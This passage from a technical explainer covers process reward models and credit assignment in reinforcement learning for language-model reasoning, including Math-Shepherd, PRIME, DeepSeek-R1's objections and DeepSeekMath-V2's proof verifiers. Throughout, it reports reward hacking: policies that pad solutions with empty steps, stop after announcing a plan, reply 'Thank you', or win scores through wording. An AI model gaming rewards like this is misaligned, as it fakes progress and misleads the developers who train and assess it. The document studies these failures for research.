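If the true chance of success from a step is p = 0.5 and it is estimated from K = 8 continuations, the standard error is about 0.18, so labels of 3/8 and 5/8 are both common for the same step. The change from one step to the next is harder to measure because it is the difference between two noisy estimates, which has a standard error of about 0.25. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Measuring a change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 would take about 800 continuations from each point. A process reward model (PRM) can average out some of this noise because it trains on many similar steps. Math-Shepherd's training data contained about 440,000 solutions.

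For convenience, Wang, Li and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard label, which is 1 if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, rather than on the chance of success itself. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.57 when p is 0.1 and 0.98 when p is 0.4. In the earlier three-step example, a poor substitution cut the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1, but its hard label would still be 1 more often than not.

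The researchers compared both labels with their own marks on 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard label was right 86% of the time at K = 4. It became less accurate with more continuations, as the formula would suggest, because one lucky success is enough for a step to be labeled correct. The soft label moved closer to the human marks as K grew. But PRMs trained on the two labels ranked solutions about equally well.

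The Math-Shepherd process reward model (PRM) chose a correct solution for 47.0% of 500 MATH problems when given 256 solutions to each from the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 45.4% for a majority vote. One solution to a Hungarian exam question shows how step scores can help. The policy adds 18, 18 + d and so on up to 18 + 5d, and gets 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The PRM's score falls from 0.99 for the first step to 0.53 for the step with this error, and to 0.38 for later steps that build on it. The ORM gave the faulty solution 0.84 and a correct one only 0.73.

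Wang, Li and colleagues also used the PRM as a reward for PPO. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied the reward. The ORM is a learned model that makes mistakes, so this comparison can't show whether the PRM would beat an exact check of the final answer.

Sampling avoids human labour but takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra solutions. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate that collecting labels in this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

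### Scoring the change in success probability

A value estimate makes a poor reward for a step, because it gives the step credit for what earlier steps achieved. If a solution already has a 0.9 chance of success, restating the question leaves the chance at 0.9, so using the value as the reward gives every restatement 0.9. When Setlur and colleagues used values from a strong model as rewards, the policy learned to write nothing but rephrasings of the question. They therefore reward *progress*, the change in the chance of success, so that a restatement gets zero.

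The same distinction matters when a program searches for a solution step by step and can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers a partial solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises a different partial solution's chance from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that ranks by value keeps the first and may drop the second, even though only the second improved. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank partial solutions by a weighted sum of value and progress.

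As explained earlier, progress measured by the policy's own chance of success adds nothing to the policy gradient, so the method uses a different model, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*. Its strength matters. One kind of prover makes K attempts with the original policy and succeeds if any of them is right, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Take a step that raises the policy's own chance from 0.1 to 0.2:

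| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The strongest prover can finish the solution from before or after a useful step, so its success rate barely changes. A very weak prover would fail from both points. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, a prover that took the best of four attempts worked better than one that took the best of two or 32. Math-Shepherd's hard label happens to estimate the success rate of a prover that takes the best of eight.

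A good prover must also rank steps in broadly the same order as the policy, or its scores will conflict with the outcome reward. It doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter prover gave the best results for both.

In the policy update, a step receives

Q(s, a) + α · A′(s, a)

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A′ is the progress under the prover, and α is a weight. Each step is paid only for its own progress. If the trainer also credited it with the progress of all later steps, the values in between would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the average update would match that from a larger outcome reward. Paying for immediate progress is what lets the method reward a good opening even when the policy goes on to fail.

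With this reward, accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policy reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. Combined with search, the trained policy also solved problems that the original policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts. According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1–2%. Setlur and colleagues kept their own PRM fixed while the policy trained.

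### A language model as judge

A developer can also ask a language model to mark the steps. This is cheaper than human marking, and the model can judge whether a step is correct, whereas sampled continuations measure how often it leads to a right answer. The model needs instructions for borderline cases. *VersaPRM* (2025), which scores steps in subjects beyond mathematics, uses a rubric with three grades. A step is "good" if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful, even if it follows a reasonable approach that later fails. A good step can also correct an earlier mistake. A correct step that only repeats earlier information is "OK".

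That last rule differs from the scheme of Uesato and colleagues, who labelled everything after the first major mistake as incorrect. Under their scheme, the step that corrects 7 × 8 = 54 and the right answer that follows would both count as incorrect.

Some judges write out their reasons for each step before labeling it. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an earlier system, GenPRM, that does this and in doing so also identifies the error. PRO-Step extends the approach to questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. A step can then be logical but unsupported by the documents, so the judge has to check both the logic and the evidence.

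Judges of this kind may generalize better than PRMs that output only a number. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which existing PRMs typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to critique each step.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Yuan and colleagues found a way to score steps without labelling any. They train an ORM on final results, but require its score for a solution y to take a particular form:

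r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both π_φ and π_ref are language models that give a probability to the whole solution. The reference model π_ref stays fixed, and training adjusts π_φ until r is high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. The constant β sets the scale. Because a language model builds a solution's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum with one score per token:

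rₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, a token with probability 0.6 under π_φ and 0.3 under π_ref scores 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035, and a token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores about −0.069. Tokens that are equally common in correct and wrong solutions should have nearly the same probability under both models, so they should score close to zero. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

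These scores have a definite relation to the whole-solution score. Adding them up to some point in the text gives

β log (average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's continuations)

This follows because e^(r(y)/β) is the ratio of the two probabilities, and averaging that ratio over the reference model's continuations leaves the ratio for the text so far. The result lies between the mean score of the continuations and the highest one. For β = 0.05, it is close to the highest. If two equally likely continuations score 0 and −1, for example, their mean is −0.5, but the result is about −0.03. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a compromise between the soft label, which they think is too low on hard problems, and the hard label, which is too high.

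The identity is true of any two language models, even untrained ones, so it can't show that the step scores are accurate. Tests of how well the scores rank solutions give better evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained a PRM on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and it ranked MATH solutions better than their reproduction of Math-Shepherd did. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

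Cui and colleagues used this kind of PRM for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. The policy and the PRM start as copies of the same model. After each batch of rollouts, a checker grades the final answers, and the trainer updates the PRM on those results. The trainer then calculates the advantages from both the PRM's token scores and the outcome reward. The PRM therefore keeps learning from the current policy's solutions without extra labels. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcome rewards alone and performed 6.9% better on difficult mathematics problems. Updating the PRM during training was essential to this result.

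It is less clear that finer credit produced the gain. PRIME credits each token with its own score plus the scores of the tokens that follow. Without a discount, this sum equals the score of the whole solution minus the score of the text before the token. The subtracted score acts as a baseline, so the new information in the reward is the PRM's score for the complete solution, added to the checker's result. Setlur and colleagues' method instead rewards each step for its own progress.

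### Ranking answers and rewarding training

Most of the evidence in favour of PRMs comes from ranking finished solutions, which requires turning the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are independent. Wang, Li and colleagues use the lowest score. The choice can change how solutions rank. A solution with 20 steps at 0.95 each has a product of 0.36 and a minimum of 0.95, while one with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60 has a product of 0.58 and a minimum of 0.60.

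Both rules suit short solutions in which a single error makes the final answer wrong. Reasoning models write long rollouts in which they try an idea, find a mistake and start again. If the PRM marks the abandoned idea as wrong, its low score still counts toward the product or minimum, even when the final answer is right. A rollout with corrected mistakes may then rank below one with an uncorrected mistake that the PRM misses.

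Reward models also become less useful as the policy gets stronger. Before PPO, Math-Shepherd's PRM chose the right answer from Mistral-7B's solutions on 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the same PRM scored 41.1% and a majority vote scored 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to evaluate the improved policy. They also found that a small reward model was worse than a majority vote at choosing among a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

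Even a process reward model (PRM) that ranks solutions well may not be useful in training. At test time nobody knows the right answer, so a PRM helps if it beats a majority vote. During training on problems with known answers, the developer can already check the result exactly, so the PRM has to add something to that check. Uesato and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Reward models cut the error rate sharply when choosing among solutions, but using the PRM instead of an outcome reward model (ORM) in reinforcement learning brought no further gain.

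Scoring errors also matter more in training than in ranking. Ranking chooses among solutions written by a fixed policy, so an error in the PRM leads to at most one bad choice. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to produce more high-scoring solutions, so the same error can affect thousands of later rollouts. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. A PRM used in training must therefore stay accurate on solutions that the policy has learned to write because the PRM scores them highly. A ranking test on a fixed set of solutions doesn't measure this.

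## Why did DeepSeek-R1 and other projects decide against rewarding steps?

DeepSeek had good results with step rewards before it gave them up. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compares two ways of rewarding a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. One used a learned model to score each complete solution, and the other used a process reward model (PRM) to score every step. The model trained on step scores did better on both benchmarks DeepSeek used.

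To turn step scores into advantages, DeepSeek subtracted the mean of all the step scores in the group from each score and divided by their standard deviation. A token in step j of a K-step solution then received the sum of the normalized scores r̃ from that step onward:

A = r̃ⱼ + r̃ⱼ₊₁ + … + r̃_K

Suppose the scores in a group average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The normalized scores are +1, +1 and −2. Tokens in the first step get 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, those in the second get −1 and those in the third get −2. The update therefore discourages the faulty step most, while an outcome reward would give the tokens in all three steps the same value.

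This comparison can't show that step scores beat an exact check of the final answer, because both rewards came from learned models. The solutions in this project were also short, with a cap of 1,024 tokens in the main training run. The following year, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained with a limit at least 32 times as high and no learned reward model.

### DeepSeek's objections

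*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

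DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but decided that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. It cautions that its failure doesn't mean PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. It gives no scores or settings for these attempts, so other groups' experiments are the better test of its reasons.

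DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, not even ones that score only the outcome, because it had seen them fail elsewhere. For general questions without a checkable answer, it used a learned model of human preferences to reward DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit a model. It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. But it did reward DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning in one language, although this slightly reduced performance, and it checked both the reasoning and the summary for harmful content. Some developers avoid rewarding the content of reasoning for a different reason, to keep it informative to the people who read it.

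Several other projects, including Mistral's, have published recipes that check final answers and leave the steps unscored. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) mentions two more, Kimi k1.5 and SimpleRL-Zoo. SimpleRL-Zoo reproduces DeepSeek's recipe on other models, so its decision not to use PRMs was hardly independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published full recipes for their reasoning models, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies reward steps.

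### Twenty steps earn more than five

Reward hacking is the easiest of DeepSeek's objections to test. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO on math problems. They labeled steps for their PRM by sampling continuations, as in Math-Shepherd. A solution's reward was the sum of its step scores, plus 5 if the final answer was right.

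If each step scores 0.9 and the scores are added up, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and a twenty-step solution earns 18. A bonus of 5 for a right answer raises a correct five-step solution to 9.5, but a wrong twenty-step solution still earns nearly twice as much.

The policy soon learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and then steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave some of these meaningless steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the total, which reached 146. Giving padding low scores is therefore not enough if those scores are still above zero.

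Gao and colleagues compared several rewards on MATH:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Final check alone | 30.58% |
| Final check and a learned outcome score | 30.57% |
| Final check and raw step scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Final check and normalized step scores, after 2 passes | 29.66% |
| Final check and normalized step scores, after 5 passes | 12.36% |
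| Final check and step scores with both repairs | 31.44% |

The learned outcome score made no difference, presumably because it only estimates what the final check already establishes. Normalizing the step scores as in *DeepSeekMath* delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In the earlier example, a step that scores 0.9 has a normalized score of +1, so ten more steps like it would add 10 to the advantage of every token before them.

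The first of the two repairs, *Clip*, replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and one that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, so the policy can gain only by avoiding bad ones.

The second, *Delta*, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. It ignores the PRM's score for the last step, because the final check covers that step. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the four rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that point on, which add up to 0.9 for the first step, 0.8 for the second and 0.3 for the third. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final result, however many steps follow.

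Under Delta, the step rewards for a whole solution add up to the first step's score. The policy chooses that step, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. But the PRM can add at most 1 to the total reward, while a right answer adds 5, so the policy gains little by raising its PRM score at the expense of the answer.

The two repairs mainly turned a large loss into a small gain. With both, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 points higher than with the final check alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues also trained five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the repaired step scores beat the final check alone on nearly every measure.

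Simpler remedies were less reliable. Gao and colleagues tested a fixed penalty for each step and length normalization by padding correct solutions with nonsense or repetition. Under both, some padded solutions still earned a higher reward than the originals.

### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on adding up the step scores. People who use a PRM to rank finished solutions often judge each one by its lowest-scoring step, so Cheng and colleagues built a training method, PURE, that does the same. It gives the lowest score as credit to every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and gives later steps no credit. A solution is then worth 0.9 whether it has five steps at 0.9 or twenty, and a solution with nineteen steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 is worth 0.2.

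PURE achieves this by reweighting the scores before an ordinary trainer adds them up. Each score r is multiplied by

e^(−r/T) / Σ e^(−r/T)

with T = 0.1 and the sum taken over all steps. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the lowest gets 99.8% of the weight.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math models, training with the plain sum collapsed at training step 25. The PRM scored steps that planned a solution higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the policy reached the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems as one trained on exact answer checks in about 30% as many training steps.

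Taking the minimum creates the opposite incentive, toward very short solutions, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. At training step 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy had begun to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you", or with nothing at all. The PRM scores each step from the text so far, so its scores can't reflect that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

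Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same weakness in a PRM from a different developer. They tried two PRMs, each time training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems with the PRM's scores as the only reward. Overall, they report PRM rewards above 0.9 with true accuracy below 4%. One of the PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find errors, so they used its lowest step score as the reward. That reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to stop after writing that it would solve the problem step by step.

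The other PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The trained policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, they had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the original policy's average was 0.246. Wording therefore accounted for (0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246), or 43%, of the increase.

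These runs are a harsh test because AIME problems are very difficult for a model of this size, so it wrote few correct solutions for a PRM to reinforce. The reward also didn't depend on the answer at all, though a developer who has the answers would use them.

Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for a random tenth of their 8,000 training problems. The process reward model (PRM) scored every solution, and an exact check added a reward of 1 for each correct answer on those 800 problems. Training was then about as stable as with answer checks alone. DeepSeek's claim that a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking fits the experiments in which the PRM was the only reward, but is too strong for those that also used exact checks.

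The average scores on five benchmarks show a gain for all three models:

| Model | Answer checks for every problem | PRM alone | PRM and answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends mostly on AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. The score there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. The average over the other four benchmarks rose by about 0.6 points. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate.

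Exact answer checks don't prevent every failure either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed within five updates of a sudden change at training step 361. The policy had started to produce long, repetitive solutions with the right answer. These passed the answer check, and the PRM, whose training data contained no such text, didn't give them lower scores.

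### What a PRM can judge

DeepSeek's doubt about judging steps extends to human labels. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labeled dataset, are wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on this dataset, so a PRM can be useful even when many of its training labels are wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what PRMs respond to by editing solutions and measuring the change in score. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Rewording a solution changed the average score by only 0.01 or 0.02, as it should. But deleting the question lowered the score by just 0.07 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for the Skywork PRM, although nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.78 on average and the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15.

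PRMs also become less reliable as problems get harder. *VeriGate* compares PRM scores with the correctness of final answers on three sets of problems. The scores distinguish correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH, but much less well on the harder DAPO-MATH-17k, where many correct solutions get low scores. A developer who wants step scores mostly for hard problems would therefore rely on the PRM where it is least accurate.

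One response is to give the PRM an easier task, which is to find the first mistake in a solution. A score of 0.7 for a step has no clear meaning, but the location of the first mistake is usually a matter of fact, and benchmarks test whether PRMs can find it. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a PRM only for this task, in a method called VPPO. They treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first mistake, and they chose that threshold using one of those benchmarks.

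A correct solution still gets 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens in an opening section before the first mistake get 0.5, and all later tokens get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are wrong, and each has 1,000 tokens, of which the first 300 get 0.5. The average is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so those 300 tokens end up with 0.5 − 0.15 = +0.35 and the rest with −0.15. Standard GRPO would provide no reward signal for this group, because all eight solutions would get the same reward.

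Wrong solutions often start with correct steps. Of 3,000 wrong solutions that Liu and colleagues sampled during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. To test whether these openings are worth keeping, the researchers gave a model 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, then restarted it 32 times from the correct opening of each wrong attempt. The restarts produced at least one correct solution to eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 original attempts.

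This experiment doesn't prove that the openings helped, because restarting from 32 openings gives up to 1,024 further attempts at a problem. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 attempts about 91% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 95% of the time, even without a good opening.

The training results are better evidence. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, VPPO, which uses the PRM only to locate mistakes, beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average for three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It also increased the share of AIME problems that the models solved at least once in 128 attempts, by 2.5 to 6.6 points. In the same experiments, adding the same PRM's average score to the final reward did worse than GRPO for all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points.

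### Who decides where a step ends?

Liu and colleagues had the policy label its own steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. At first they rewarded every step before the first mistake, and the policy began to split its work into many small steps. If a long step contains an error near its end, the whole step counts as wrong. If the same reasoning is split into ten short steps, nine of them may count as correct, so the policy gets more reward.

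Liu and colleagues addressed this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, where the extra small steps tend to fall. They excluded as many tokens as the question contains, because this worked best in their tests. The number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved, but they acknowledge that this rule is unlikely to be the best everywhere and that the method still depends on numbered steps.

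Cheng and colleagues saw the opposite behavior. In one version of their method, they subtracted the average reward per step as a baseline, which penalized solutions with more steps. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left the PRM with nothing to compare. They fixed this with a baseline that counts tokens instead of steps, because the policy can change the length of a step more easily than the amount of text a token covers.

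DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define is more serious in training than in ranking, because the policy can change how it divides its reasoning to earn more reward. PRIME, by Cui and colleagues, avoids having to define a step by scoring individual tokens.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only for groups in which no solution passes the final check. For groups with both right and wrong answers, the method is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, the outcome rewards are all the same and give GRPO no signal, so the PRM's scores supply the advantages. A flaw in the PRM can't outweigh a correct answer, because the PRM's scores are never used in a group that contains one.

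In those groups, *VeriGate* gives each step the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels the benefit of any trick that raises all the sums by the same amount, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write more steps. For example, if two wrong solutions have five and twenty steps, all scored 0.9, the short solution's sums run from 4.5 down to 0.9 and the long one's from 18 down to 0.9. The mean over all 25 steps is 8.1. Every step of the short solution is below that mean and the first eleven steps of the long one are above it, so the update favors the longer solution even though neither is better.

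The restriction limits the damage if the policy starts to solve the problem, because the final check then takes over from the PRM. How often that happens depends on the problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 41.7% and 79.2%. The PRM would therefore guide most of the updates on DAPO-MATH, at least at first.

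The *VeriGate* experiments trained models on MATH, where the PRM is more accurate. Average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. There was also less reward hacking than in runs that used the PRM's score as the reward for the whole solution.

### Do the repairs answer DeepSeek?

These repairs show that step scores can add something to a final check:

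| Method | Use of the PRM | Size of models | Gain over final checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Limits how much step scores can add | 1.5 billion | 0.9 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Counts the worst step | 1.5 to 7 billion | 2.7 to 5.0 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Finds the first mistake | 4 to 8 billion | 1.4 to 1.9 points |
| *VeriGate* | Scores steps when every attempt fails | 1.5 to 7 billion | about 12% to 20% |

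The gains come from different models and benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Gao and colleagues' figure is for the one model whose results appear in the earlier table.

None of the policies had more than 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 was built on a model with 671 billion. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, but the same approach worked on larger models. The benefit of step scores might also shrink or grow with model size. A stronger policy finds more correct solutions without step scores, and may be better at finding flaws in a PRM.

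How much compute step scores require depends on whether the PRM needs retraining. Liu and colleagues found that scoring solutions with a fixed 7-billion-parameter PRM made each training step only about 10% slower. But a fixed reward model can stop being good enough as the policy improves, as happened with Math-Shepherd. For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek retrained the reward model on the policy's new solutions, mixed with 10% of older data, and the policy improved significantly, especially in the first round. A long run on a large model would probably need several rounds of retraining, and the published fixes don't show how much compute that would take.

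DeepSeek's decision not to reward steps was reasonable for problems with known answers. Checking the final answer took little compute, was hard to exploit and was enough to produce large improvements, and nobody had shown that a process reward model (PRM) would improve a model of that size. The fixes for PRMs weaken the claim that PRMs must fail, but they all work by reducing the PRM's influence, and the most stable ones also keep an exact check of the answer.

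### Grading proofs

Proofs require a different approach because they have no final answer to match. A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so a model can always end with the right sentence, and only its argument can be right or wrong. Models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and tend to accept invalid proofs when asked to check them.

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for this kind of problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model, the *verifier*, to grade whole proofs. It lists the flaws it finds and then gives one of three marks:

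- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

This gives partial credit for a finished result, so nobody has to define a step. The middle mark requires an argument that basically works, which makes it harder to earn than the credit some code rewards gave to programs that merely ran.

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to mark a sample of them. They trained the verifier by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's mark and s is the expert's. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 0 therefore receives a reward of 0.5.

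A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and justifying it with flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the listed flaws are real and whether they justify the mark. Experts supplied the examples for this as well. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward for the right mark by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct mark with invented reasons earns little or no reward.

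After this change, the average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so some increase was to be expected even if the criticisms had not become more truthful.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, the *generator*. They noticed that the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they made it assess each proof after writing it. Provided that it keeps to the required format, its reward is

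0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (quality of its self-assessment)

Accuracy here is again 1 minus the difference between the two marks. If the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for a better proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it answers.

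As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the marking by running the verifier on each new proof many times. Whenever it reported a flaw, they ran the meta-verifier on the report several times and used the majority result to decide whether the report was valid. A proof received the lowest mark from any run, provided that enough of the reports giving that mark were valid. If no report of a flaw was valid, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, automatic marks replaced all human marks, and spot checks found that they agreed well with expert judgment.

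The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts, not DeepSeek's verifier, marked these proofs. But the model wrote at least 64 proofs of each problem, examined each one 64 times and improved the best over as many as 16 rounds, so some of its success comes from using grading to select and revise proofs after training. Shao and colleagues also don't compare their three marks with a pass-or-fail mark, so the value of the middle mark is unknown.

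*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a learned reward can support strong reasoning if its developers keep testing and retraining the grader. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid that work with DeepSeek-R1, where it could compare the model's answers with reference answers instead.

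## Why are value functions harder to learn for reasoning than for board games?

A value function, or critic, is another way to give credit within a solution. Because the trainer uses its estimates only to divide up the final reward, the policy has less to gain from exploiting them than from exploiting step rewards. Programs that play backgammon and Go depend on such estimates. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained their reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, without critics. Researchers who tested critics trained for language models found that many could hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones.

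### How PPO uses its critic

In PPO the critic is usually a language model about as large as the policy, with a final layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. It reads a rollout and gives an estimate V at every token. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared error

(V(sₜ) − R)²

averaged over all tokens, where R is the final reward. Every token in a rollout therefore has the same target, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The critic can still learn values in between, because similar passages occur in both right and wrong solutions. But a solution of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 training examples with only one independent result, a more extreme case of the repetition that led AlphaGo's first value network to memorize games.

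PPO turns these estimates into advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). It first calculates the change in value at each token:

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At the last token, the reward R replaces V(sₜ₊₁). The advantage is then a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, works much as it does in TD-Gammon. Take the earlier three-step solution, in which the chance of success goes from 0.4 to 0.1, then to 0.6, and ends at 1:

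| Step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitution | −0.3 | +0.05 | +0.6 |
| Recovery | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Correct finish | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

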